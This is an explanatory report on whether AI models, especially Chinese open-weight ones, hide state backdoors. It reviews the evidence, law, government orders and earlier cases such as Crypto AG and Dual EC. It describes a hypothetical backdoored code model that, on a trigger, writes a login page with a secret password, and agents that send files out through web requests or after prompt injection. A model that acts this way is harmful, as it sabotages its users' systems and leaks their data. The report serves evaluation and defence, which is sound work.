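# Hidden state access in AI models: the claims, the evidence and how they can be tested

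## What the claims say and where hidden access could sit

Since early 2025, governments, companies and commentators have warned that AI models may contain hidden functions that serve the government of the country they come from. Most of these warnings concern China, whose developers publish many of the most widely used downloadable models. In July 2026 a Chinese regulator issued a similar warning about an American product.

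A buyer or an official usually meets the question when someone says that a capable foreign model, free to download and cheap to run, has a backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the US House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies adopt them because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with American systems. The two committees also warned that the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This means that a hidden difference could exist, but it does not establish whether the model on offer has one or who would have put it there.

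### Four claims in one sentence

"It has a backdoor" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The access is possible | The design leaves room for a hidden function | An analysis of the system, or an experiment in which researchers build such a function themselves |
| The feature is present | This version of this product contains it | A finding in the product itself that other people can reproduce |
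| The feature is deliberate | Someone put it there on purpose and concealed it | Development records, testimony, or a design with no plausible innocent use |
| A state is involved | A government ordered the feature or benefits from it | Orders, payments, legal demands, or proof that an agency received the data |

The first claim has wide support. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, called a planted backdoor "theoretically possible" in an August 2026 Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished, but he knew of no documented instance. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that US officials fear hidden backdoors that would steal users' information, but that nobody had established this with solid evidence. Both judgements date from the summer of 2026, before the House committees' report, which has a classified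 annex, so outsiders cannot weigh everything that Congress has seen.

An accuser does not have to prove the claims in order. A state can benefit from a flaw that nobody planted if its hackers find it first. It can also obtain data from a company through a legal demand, even if the product has no hidden feature. A developer might hide a feature for commercial reasons, perhaps to catch competitors who copy its model, without any government knowing. If a state benefits from a flaw, that is weak evidence that it directed someone to plant it, because several parties can benefit from the same flaw.

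### Weights and what a download contains

A large language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training until the model's output resembles the examples it learns from. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, an issue brief on Chinese models, defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, use and modify on their own machines. A hosted service keeps the model on its developer's or another company's computers, and users reach it through an app, a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

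An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because its developer may release the weights without the training data. According to KrASIA, this is true of all the Chinese models at the centre of the debate, including DeepSeek's. A buyer therefore receives the result of the training but no account of how the developer arrived at it. The explainer *Open-weight AI models* notes that the weights contain the effects of training, but nobody can look at a trillion numbers and recover the original dataset. A buyer also cannot tell from the weights whether someone slipped unusual examples into that dataset.

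Some developers outside China are also secretive about training. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that closed models are black boxes by nature, because outsiders cannot see the training data or tell whether a backdoor exists. Most of the leading American models are closed, and their customers cannot examine the weights either.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

An invented example shows how a backdoor in the weights would work. A company offers a model that writes computer code. During training, someone adds a few hundred examples in which a request mentions the Northmere Water Authority and the answer is a login page that accepts a second, secret password. The model learns this association. When an engineer at Northmere asks for a login page and mentions the authority, the model produces one that accepts the secret password, while other customers get ordinary code.

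The name "Northmere Water Authority" is the trigger, the input or circumstance that activates the backdoor. The payload is what the backdoor then does, in this case writing the second password into the code. Even if the backdoor works as designed, the planter gains access only if Northmere's engineer accepts the code, its reviewers miss the extra password, and the planter can reach the finished page over a network.

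In its guide to attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a "trojan" as a malicious, hard-to-detect change to a model that alters its function when an attacker gives a signal. The trigger has to be rare, because users would become suspicious if it turned up often in normal use. Rarity also makes the backdoor hard to find. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that tens of billions of weights are hard to inspect, and that a model which misbehaves only on a highly specific input can pass the leading safety benchmarks. This is the strongest form of the worry, and it explains why a clean test result leaves some doubt, but it shows only what could escape notice and is not evidence that any particular model has a backdoor.

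Corso is sceptical about the same mechanism. Whoever plants the backdoor must poison the training data with conditional triggers, and he said that current models struggle to retain these reliably. Researchers can test how reliably models retain triggers by planting their own in experiments.

Official definitions of "backdoor" differ on whether it must be intentional. NIST's computer security glossary, in its entry *backdoor*, defines it as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system, which would include a maintenance login that the maker forgot to document. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which reported in 2020, defined it as "an intentionally designed vulnerability", as reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. Both definitions concern access to a computer, whereas the trojan in NIST's guide need only change what a model does. A definition for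 AI models has to cover both, so this report uses "backdoor" to mean a deliberately hidden function that gives someone access or control, or changes behaviour, under conditions that this person has chosen.

### Five places where access could sit

Hidden access to an AI product could sit in the hosted service, the client software, the code that loads the model, the weights, or the code and commands that the model produces. The location greatly affects what an intruder could do.

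The operator of a hosted service has the most direct access to what users send. It receives every prompt, including anything pasted in or attached, and can keep a copy. Fedasiuk points out that a single API request carries the user's query, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3 model. A startup that builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's API therefore sends pieces of its own code with every call. The operator can also change the model at any time or alter the answers that one customer gets, and it needs no backdoor in the weights for any of this.

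Exposure at this point depends on who runs the computers. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argued in a July 2026 Semafor item that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, regardless of who made the model. If an American cloud company runs a Chinese model's weights, the prompts go to the American company. Fedasiuk says that material users send to servers in China in effect goes into a database open to the Chinese government. As a technical matter, the operator of a hosted service sees the prompts in any country, but the claim of state involvement also depends on what the law allows and how agencies use it.

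Client software runs on the user's side, as a phone app, a web page or a coding tool on a developer's laptop. It can collect data that the user never typed, such as the device's identifiers, location or language settings. Its access depends on the permissions that the user and the operating system grant. Coding tools often have broad permissions because they need to read and edit files. The allegations about code on DeepSeek's login page and about a feature of Claude Code, the coding tool of the American company Anthropic, both concern client software, and neither is evidence about the weights of the underlying models.

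Someone who downloads a model avoids the developer's service and app but still needs a program to load the files and run the model. This program is ordinary software, and if it is malicious, it can do whatever the user's account can do, such as read documents, install other programs or connect to a distant server. Some model files can also contain code that runs when they are opened, while other formats hold only numbers.

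To show that the danger is more than theoretical, Fedasiuk cites the security firm Protect AI, which found over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. He gives the figure right after a passage about backdoors in weights, but a count of suspicious files does not show that anyone has trained a trigger into a model. The count also covers a platform that developers from many countries use, and a file that a scanner marks as suspicious may be harmless.

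### Why weights cannot open a connection, and what tools change

The weights are the part of a model that worries people most, but they can do the least on their own. To run a model, a program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. To contact another computer, a program has to ask the operating system for a connection, and nothing in this arithmetic does that. Kimchi's *A model weight file can't call home! The case for Open-weight models* (2026), a vendor's blog post, makes this point. The vendor has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on trusting the vendor.

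Developers who release a model's weights also give up control over what users do with them and can no longer see it, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. A downloaded copy stays the same unless its owner changes it.

Weights can still make a model produce harmful text. The Northmere password is one example. Others are a summary that leaves out an inconvenient fact, or advice that turns bad only for one kind of user. Weights could also conceivably leak data indirectly. Someone could prepare them to memorise a buyer's private documents when the buyer trains the model further on those documents, and later extract the documents by questioning the buyer's public chatbot. Even then, the data leaves as output from a chatbot that the buyer has made public.

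Much therefore depends on what happens to the output. If a person reads it on a screen, a dangerous command is just a line of text. But NIST's guide describes applications that turn a model's output into a command which a computer executes without human supervision. It also describes agents, in which software runs the model in a loop, acts on its output and feeds the result back as new input. When the model outputs a tool request in an agreed format, the surrounding program runs the tool. Suppose an agent has permission to read a company's files and to fetch web pages. A set of weights with a suitable trigger could produce a request for a web address that contains the text of a contract. By fetching that address, the agent program would send the contract to someone else's server, even though the weights had only produced text.

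Generated code can extend hidden access beyond the model, because the code can keep running for years in systems that have no link to it. For example, a behavior hidden in the model's weights could put a backdoor in the code for a water authority's login page, and a search of the model's network traffic would not find it.

This explains much of an apparent disagreement between experts. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nikkei Asia that for a Chinese open model on the user's own infrastructure, sending data back to Beijing "simply cannot happen". James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned in Scientific American that "we might not know if they phone home in some ways with our data". Miller is right about weights that run under trustworthy loading code on a machine with no outside connection. His statement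 is too strong for an agent with internet access, which could send data out through that connection, as Landay warns. Users can largely control which of these situations applies. NIST recommends that designers treat a model as an untrusted component and build the application so that hostile output can do little damage, for instance by limiting the addresses an agent may contact.

NIST explains that instructions in an untrusted web page or document can hijack an agent while it works. Whoever controls the page can do this to a model that its developer trained in good faith, so an agent sending a file to a stranger is not proof that its weights contain a backdoor.

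### What else goes by the name of backdoor

Public discussion often treats quite different problems as one danger. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an early-2025 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers in a few paragraphs weak safeguards against misuse, the storage of user data in China, code linked to the state-owned company China Mobile, and poor encryption. Each of these could matter to a buyer, but they call for different remedies, and only some involve anything hidden.

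An accidental vulnerability is a flaw that nobody intended. If the model in the example wrote weak login pages for all its customers because it had learned from bad public code, an attacker who noticed could get into Northmere's systems just as easily as if the flaw were deliberate. The faulty code alone seldom reveals whether anyone intended the flaw. Even a flaw that appears more often for one group of users can be accidental, since mentioning a government agency changes the prompt and so changes the output in ways that no one planned. *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found such differences in code from some Chinese models, but stated that its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

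Some data collection is deliberate but disclosed. DeepSeek says in its privacy policy, as CSIS notes, that it stores users' data in China under Chinese law. A company with trade secrets may have good reason to avoid such a service, and a government may be able to demand the data, even if there is no backdoor. Collection that a company conceals is a harder case. China's National Vulnerability Database called the Claude Code feature a "security backdoor" because, it said, the tool could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without consent. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* quotes an Anthropic engineer who described the feature as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and the copying of models. Settling such a dispute requires knowing what the software transmitted and what the company had told its users, neither of which can be inferred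 from the maker's nationality.

Political censorship comes closest to a backdoor in form. A model that refuses questions about Taiwanese independence, or answers them with the official line, changes its behaviour under a condition that someone chose. Chinese law requires models, their outputs and their training data to reflect "Core Socialist Values", according to Help Net Security. The behaviour can therefore be deliberate and directed by a state, but the rule is public, users can see the refusal, and the refusal gives nobody access to their data or computers. A slanted answer that looks neutral is harder to notice and so closer to a backdoor. Censorship may also come from a filter in the hosted service rather than from the weights, in which case the downloaded model does not include it.

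American models also reflect political restrictions abroad, though their developers may not have intended it. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked models from four American developers, including Meta, to criticize various governments. The models refused more than twice as often when the government was one that restricts political speech. Fortune also describes a study in *Nature* with evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data and can influence answers about China. A state can therefore shape what a model writes without its developer's cooperation, and we can't tell from a slanted answer alone who arranged it.

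## What law, ownership and official decisions can show

Governments that restrict foreign AI models mostly argue that a state can compel the companies in its jurisdiction, so their products may end up serving it. When the US House began its inquiry into Chinese models in April 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that Chinese AI companies are "beholden to Chinese law" and could turn over American customers' data if Beijing asked. In the same statement, reproduced in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, he said that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". A statute can support his claim about data, but supporting the one about vulnerabilities would require examining the models.

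### The Chinese duty to help the intelligence services

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Under Article 7, all organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and must keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies, when working lawfully, ask organisations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. The Chinese verb translated here as "ask", *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "require", and English translations differ. Other articles let the agencies operate in China and abroad, and allow up to 15 days' detention for people who obstruct them.

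The duty is broad, with no exception for private companies or for data about foreigners. Neither article defines "support" or mentions software, so it is unclear from the text whether an agency could order a developer to alter a product.

Defenders of Chinese companies argue that the words "in accordance with law" mean a company must give only the help that another law already lets the agencies demand. Lawyers for the telecoms manufacturer Huawei told the US communications regulator in 2018 that no Chinese law authorises the government to order backdoors in equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse in practice, and he doubted that it could. Lai You-hao of Taiwan's Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology Research Institute similarly argues in The Tribune's *China's AI push raises concerns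 for democracies over data security, rights* that Chinese AI systems operate without independent judicial oversight, so a user has nobody to appeal to.

In February 2025, after several governments had restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry said that it had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally and never would. This denial does not rule out demands for data that Chinese law permits.

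If Clarke is right, Articles 7 and 14 add little to the case against Chinese products. The case would then rest on the party and government's power over companies, which existed before 2017 and would remain if the law were repealed. If the narrow reading is right, the agencies can still legally obtain data that a company in China holds. The two sides differ most over whether the state could make a company build something it would not otherwise build.

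### American powers over data

Critics of this argument often cite two American laws. The first is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and has to renew periodically. It allows the government to compel American communications providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States for intelligence purposes. A court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures each year, but not the individual targets. A provider that receives a directive must secretly give the government "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other companies with access to the equipment that carries or stores communications.

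The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies mainly to criminal investigations. It confirms that a provider under American jurisdiction must hand over data in its possession, custody or control in response to a valid warrant or order, wherever the data is stored. American authorities can therefore use a warrant to obtain a German company's prompts from its American supplier, even if the supplier stores them in Frankfurt.

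The American laws contain safeguards that the Chinese law lacks. A provider can challenge a Section 702 directive in court, and the government publishes some figures on its use of Section 702. These safeguards protect foreigners abroad less than they protect Americans, because Section 702 exists to collect foreigners' communications. So a European who sends prompts to an American service has the same kind of exposure as an American who sends them to a Chinese one, though the two governments have different track records and face different checks.

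A government can also use its authority over a company without collecting any data. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* reports that in mid-2026 the US government briefly suspended non-US users' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government acted openly, and European customers lost access without any hidden function in the software.

### What follows from a legal power, and from ownership

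A law of this kind shows that a state can make a demand, but not that it has made one, that the company complied, or that any product contains a hidden feature. How much a legal power matters also depends on how the customer gets the model.

Legal power gives a state most of what it needs to obtain prompts sent to a hosted service, because the operator already has them and an agency needs only to demand them. Once someone has downloaded a model, the state can only order the developer to change the next release. A state that wanted access through the weights would have had to act before publication, and the developer's staff would have had to build a working backdoor.

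The Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* reports that rules from 2023 require any model a company offers to the Chinese public to pass a state security review before publication. Officials can therefore examine models and refuse approval. This doesn't show that they ask for hidden functions, since they would review models for censorship whether or not they did.

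A state can also influence a company by owning shares in it or funding it, without citing any law. In their November 2026 report, the two House committees led by the House Homeland Security Committee described leading Chinese developers as loss-making firms that rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. But DeepSeek, the company that governments restrict most often, is privately owned, as the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acknowledged when it banned the company's products. If Chinese law and the party's influence reach every company in China, a state shareholding only slightly strengthens the case against any one of them.

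Knowing who owns a product may also tell a buyer little about the model inside it. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor's customers dealt with an American company under American law, even though the model's weights originated in Beijing.

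### The American order against DeepSeek

DHS has gone further than most agencies in giving public reasons. Its Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 bars DeepSeek's products from the computer systems of American civilian agencies. DHS made the order public on 19 October 2026, but press reports disagree about when it issued the order. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* gives 26 July. MeriTalk, which quotes the signed order, gives 24 July. The law firm Wiley gives the same date in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) and adds that the order took effect that day.

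Most of the reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. DHS wrote that the company's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and that DeepSeek collects personal details when users open an account and may track their devices. Government employees might type sensitive material into prompts, and China could combine it with public data to produce "actionable intelligence". These are sound reasons for an agency not to use a service that stores data in China, and they would apply even if its models had no backdoor. CyberScoop points out that some of them, such as the collection of personal data, could apply to American models too.

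DHS then wrote that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities," according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the next sentence, in which DHS supports the claim with published research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The security firm NowSecure did that research, according to TechRadar's *US Government issues order to remove all DeepSeek products*.

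MeriTalk reports that DHS also cited forensic analyses that found security and privacy vulnerabilities, and warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content. DHS called the flaws vulnerabilities and did not allege that anyone planted them, so they may be ordinary mistakes. Flaws in the app are a good reason to keep it off government phones, but they are no evidence of malware in the weights, which people can download without installing the app. The US government's AI standards centre had already tested the models themselves and found them easier to hijack than American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). That result shows a weakness in the models but does not show that they contain malware.

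The gap matters because DHS gave its weakest evidence for the widest part of the ban, which covers other companies' products. Agencies must remove any developed "using DeepSeek implementations", and Wiley advises contractors that they have three business days to report any they find. Suppose an American firm runs DeepSeek's weights in its own data centre and sells a document-search tool to the Treasury. The Treasury's prompts go to the American firm, so the reasons about Chinese servers, accounts and device tracking no longer apply. Malware and bad output remain possible, but the published support for the malware concern is the research on the iPhone app.

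It may have had better evidence than it published. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that reviews suppliers, recommended the order. The council's recommendations are not public, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, which covers an earlier order against a Swiss company. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

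The Department of War also used the same statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to exclude an American developer, Anthropic. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the dispute began when Anthropic refused a contract term. The judges held that a supplier can be a "supply chain risk" without hostile intent. They accepted that the way Anthropic trains its Claude model could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. A California court had earlier struck down a separate exclusion under another law, which concerns risks from an "adversary".

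An order under this act does not require proof, or even an allegation, of a backdoor. An order against DeepSeek is therefore no more proof of a hidden function than the one against Anthropic.

### What Congress has published

In April 2025 the House Select Committee reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government had designated a Chinese military company. It also found that the model covertly censored and manipulated information as Chinese law requires. These findings concern data that goes through the hosted service and the content of the model's answers, and neither describes a trigger in the weights.

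Some of the confusion comes from the word "backdoor". At a House hearing that month, Representative Jay Obernolte said that DeepSeek gives the Chinese Communist Party "a backdoor to this sensitive information", meaning the personal data that people share with AI systems (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). He was describing a company that receives its users' data in the ordinary way and answers to a government he distrusts. A reader who saw only the word might think that someone had found a backdoor in the model.

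The second inquiry was broader. The two committees opened it on 29 April 2026 and named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In Finding 5 of their report, published on 20 November, they warned that the models "can differ" in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is weaker than Moolenaar's claim in April that the models introduce hidden vulnerabilities.

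The committees described the evidence for the inquiry as a whole. They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash, and reviewed some internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings, held closed meetings with agencies and researchers, and used published work, including a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Uren, who reviewed the report for Lawfare, called it "a bit handwavy" on the specific risks of using Chinese models. He added that any AI system probably has security problems that are hard to detect.

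The foreword is more specific about other dangers. The committees cite a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that can write complete cyber exploits, and a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Both examples concern misuse, which does not require a backdoor in the model. The report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence for Finding 5, or it may deal with something else.

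According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees recommend banning all Chinese-developed models, not just DeepSeek, from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

### Other governments, and the replies

Cybernews reports that Belgium, Italy and Taiwan have barred officials from using DeepSeek, and that Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands have restricted it. These decisions would corroborate one another only if each government had examined the product and found the same thing. Taiwan generally bans Chinese software, services and hardware from government agencies, so it didn't need a finding about DeepSeek to bar it. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app for the public in January 2025 on privacy grounds, because it considered the company's answers about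 personal data insufficient.

China has made the same kind of argument about an American company. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chips, Lingua Sinica reported. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, but published no technical finding with the summons. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

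The regulator had some reason to ask, because Congress was discussing a law that would have required a tracking function. But a bill is evidence of what some politicians want, and can't show what is in a chip that a company has already shipped. Likewise, Article 7 can't show what is in a Chinese model. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the matter either, since a company with a secret backdoor would also deny it.

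Chinese officials have mostly responded to the American measures by disputing the motive behind them. After the DeepSeek order, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to the "over-generalization of national security" and the politicisation of trade and technology, TechRadar reports. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, published in the state-run Global Times, Gao and Huang (2026) wrote that American politicians, executives and academics increasingly frame Chinese models as security threats, and linked this to the release of strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Commercial rivalry may well affect which warnings get attention, but self-interested warnings can still be correct.

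### The state of the public record

By August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, although American officials were citing backdoors as a reason for restrictions. Viola Zhou reported this for the magazine Rest of World, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*. Since then, the DeepSeek order has stated that the models "may" contain malware, and the House committees have written that differences "can" exist.

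Zhou's finding covers only what people have published. An intelligence agency that found a backdoor might keep quiet to protect its methods, or to watch who used it. The finding also concerns only backdoors in the strict sense, not the censorship, data collection and careless security that researchers have documented. How reassuring it is depends on how hard people have looked and how often their methods would detect an existing backdoor.

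### Restricting before proof

The best argument for acting without proof is that waiting could make the problem harder to fix. The House committees compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove than hardware. Someone can download a model once, adapt it and rename it, and it can then end up in other products whose makers do not disclose its origin. If good evidence of a backdoor emerged in 2030, agencies might not know which of their systems contained the model.

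This case is stronger because backdoors are hard to detect. If tests can miss a rare trigger, a government that waits for proof may wait until someone has used the backdoor. A government also owes no company a contract, so it can reject a supplier because of a risk that it could not prove in court.

Whether a foreign model is worth replacing depends on the cost of replacement, the possible damage and the added risk. Suppose a tax agency could replace its foreign model for $2 million, and hidden access to the agency's records would do $500 million of damage. If officials put the added risk from the foreign model at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $5 million and they should replace it, but at 0.1 per cent the expected loss is $500,000 and they should keep it. The added risk is the difference between the two suppliers, because the replacement might have hidden flaws too. No public evidence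 supports either figure for that difference, so officials with the same facts can reasonably disagree. For a tool that summarises public web pages, the possible damage is so small that replacement would rarely be worth the money.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, replies that governments should handle the risk from Chinese models like the risk from any other model, through mandatory safety testing. This would also cover a flawed or compromised American model, which a ban based on nationality would allow. The case for precaution rests on the possibility that tests may miss what matters, and this is a weakness of MacCarthy's proposal. But a ban has the same problem with every model it permits.

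Some precautions work whether or not a test would find anything. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Fedasiuk, who has warned about backdoors himself, told Rest of World that labeling products built on Chinese models and training the models further to remove censorship could handle the risk without a ban. He may be too optimistic about the training. Lingua Sinica cites a study by the China Media Project, a research group, in which developers struggled to remove political guidance from Chinese models.

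Restricting Chinese models can also be expensive. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text through an API, and the committees concede that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative. A government can bear that cost for its most sensitive systems more easily than a small company can for all of its software.

The two positions are closest on hosted services, where the operator certainly receives the data and is subject to the law. Jürgen Seitz, a German professor who wants Europe to adopt Chinese open models for now, still advises running them on European servers. This keeps the prompts out of China's legal reach, but it would not remove any backdoor in the weights.

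## How earlier claims of state backdoors were settled

Intelligence agencies have hidden weaknesses in commercial products before, so it is reasonable to suspect that a state might try the same with an AI model. The best-documented cases involve cipher machines and encryption software, and the longest public inspection of a suspected product was of Chinese telecoms equipment. Engineers who took these products apart could sometimes show that a weakness existed, but they rarely learned who was responsible until someone released internal papers.

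### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1977 its former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence agencies owned the company and ordered it to build weaknesses into machines meant for export. Proof that he was right became public only in 2020.

*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), reconstructs the police inquiry into the claim of tampering. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in April 1979 the office recommended examining a suspect machine from abroad. It took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor finally refute the claim. Its engineers had found that the machine's circuits did not match the user manual, which could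 mean tampering or just a bad manual. The office then concentrated on the machines in use in Switzerland and had no staff left for the police's question.

The agencies had designed the weakness to survive such an examination. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes how it worked, using internal histories by the CIA and the BND, the German foreign intelligence service. An electronic cipher machine generates a long stream of characters that should look random. An analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) realised that a designer could make this stream repeat at intervals short enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The machines did not send their keys to anyone. The agencies still had to intercept the messages, but could then break some in seconds instead of months. Their rules for rigged designs required weaknesses to be "undetectable by usual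 statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error.

Two of Crypto's own engineers, Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, tested one model and concluded that they could break it by comparing 100 characters of scrambled text with the original message. They could tell that the design was poor and that managers did not welcome questions about it, but they did not know who owned the company. Customers who complained got a false explanation. When Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War of 1982, a company adviser who secretly worked with the agencies blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying.

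The police investigated again after Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Between March and November 1994 they questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees and board members. Only two reported alleged tampering, and the rest knew only rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with West German capital, but had not identified the owners when they closed the case in May 1995.

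According to GPDel, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had already learned in autumn 1993 that American and German agencies owned Crypto. The service told the police that it had no sign of this, and collected technical details so that it could break the weak machines' encryption itself.

Journalists from the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF settled the matter in February 2020, using a 96-page CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. These describe how the two agencies bought Crypto in 1970 for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership through shares that required no names in the registration documents. The Germans left at the end of 1993, and the CIA carried on until 2018. American and German officials did not dispute the documents. GPDel, which got its own copy of the CIA history from Swiss intelligence, had no doubt that the history was authentic,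 although it found mistakes in the passages about Switzerland.

GPDel could also check the story against Swiss intelligence files stored in a converted wartime bunker. It called their survival a stroke of luck, because the Swiss services had destroyed many other records, some of them illegally. If the papers had not survived and leaked, the best public evidence would still be the testimony of former employees and the signals office's inconclusive 1983 finding.

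### Dual EC and the missing key

The second case concerns a published formula. Encryption software needs random numbers for its secret keys, and it usually produces them with a generator, a fixed procedure that stretches a small amount of true randomness into many numbers. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST approved four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) traced its history in *Dual EC* and found that the NSA had supplied it, although none of the documents published at the time mentioned this.

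The standard contains two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Here, a curve is a large set of points with a rule for multiplying any point by a whole number to get another point. A computer can do this multiplication quickly, but no known method can recover the multiplier from only the starting point and the result in a realistic time.

The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and repeats three steps:

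1. It multiplies P by the state and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result, r.
2. It multiplies Q by r, takes the horizontal coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest.
3. It multiplies P by r, and the horizontal coordinate becomes the next state.

Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. If they can work out the point rQ from the output, they can multiply it by e to get the next state, since e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP. From that state they can calculate everything the generator will produce afterwards.

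Suppose P and Q were ordinary numbers, with Q equal to 5 and P equal to 15, so that e is 3. If r is 7, the generator outputs 7 × 5 = 35 and its next state is 7 × 15 = 105. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and knows e can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105, the generator's next state. Anyone can find e in this example by dividing 15 by 5, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent division on the curve. However, someone who picks e first and calculates P or Q from it doesn't need to do the division.

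The 16 dropped bits hardly slow the attacker down. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, a short conference talk from August 2007, the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson proposed trying all 65,536 possible values of those bits. About half of them correspond to a point on the curve, which leaves roughly 32,000 candidates for the next state. The attacker then keeps the candidate that correctly predicts the next piece of output. Shumow and Ferguson tested this by replacing Q with a point they had made from a number they chose. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. An eavesdropper can often get that much, because encrypted connections send some random numbers openly.

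This proved that the design allowed a backdoor. It could not show that anyone had the key to the official version, because a suitable e exists for every possible Q on these curves, even one chosen innocently. The published points do not reveal whether anyone knows e. To find e themselves, Shumow and Ferguson would have had to solve the problem that protects the generator from anyone without the key. They told their audience that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

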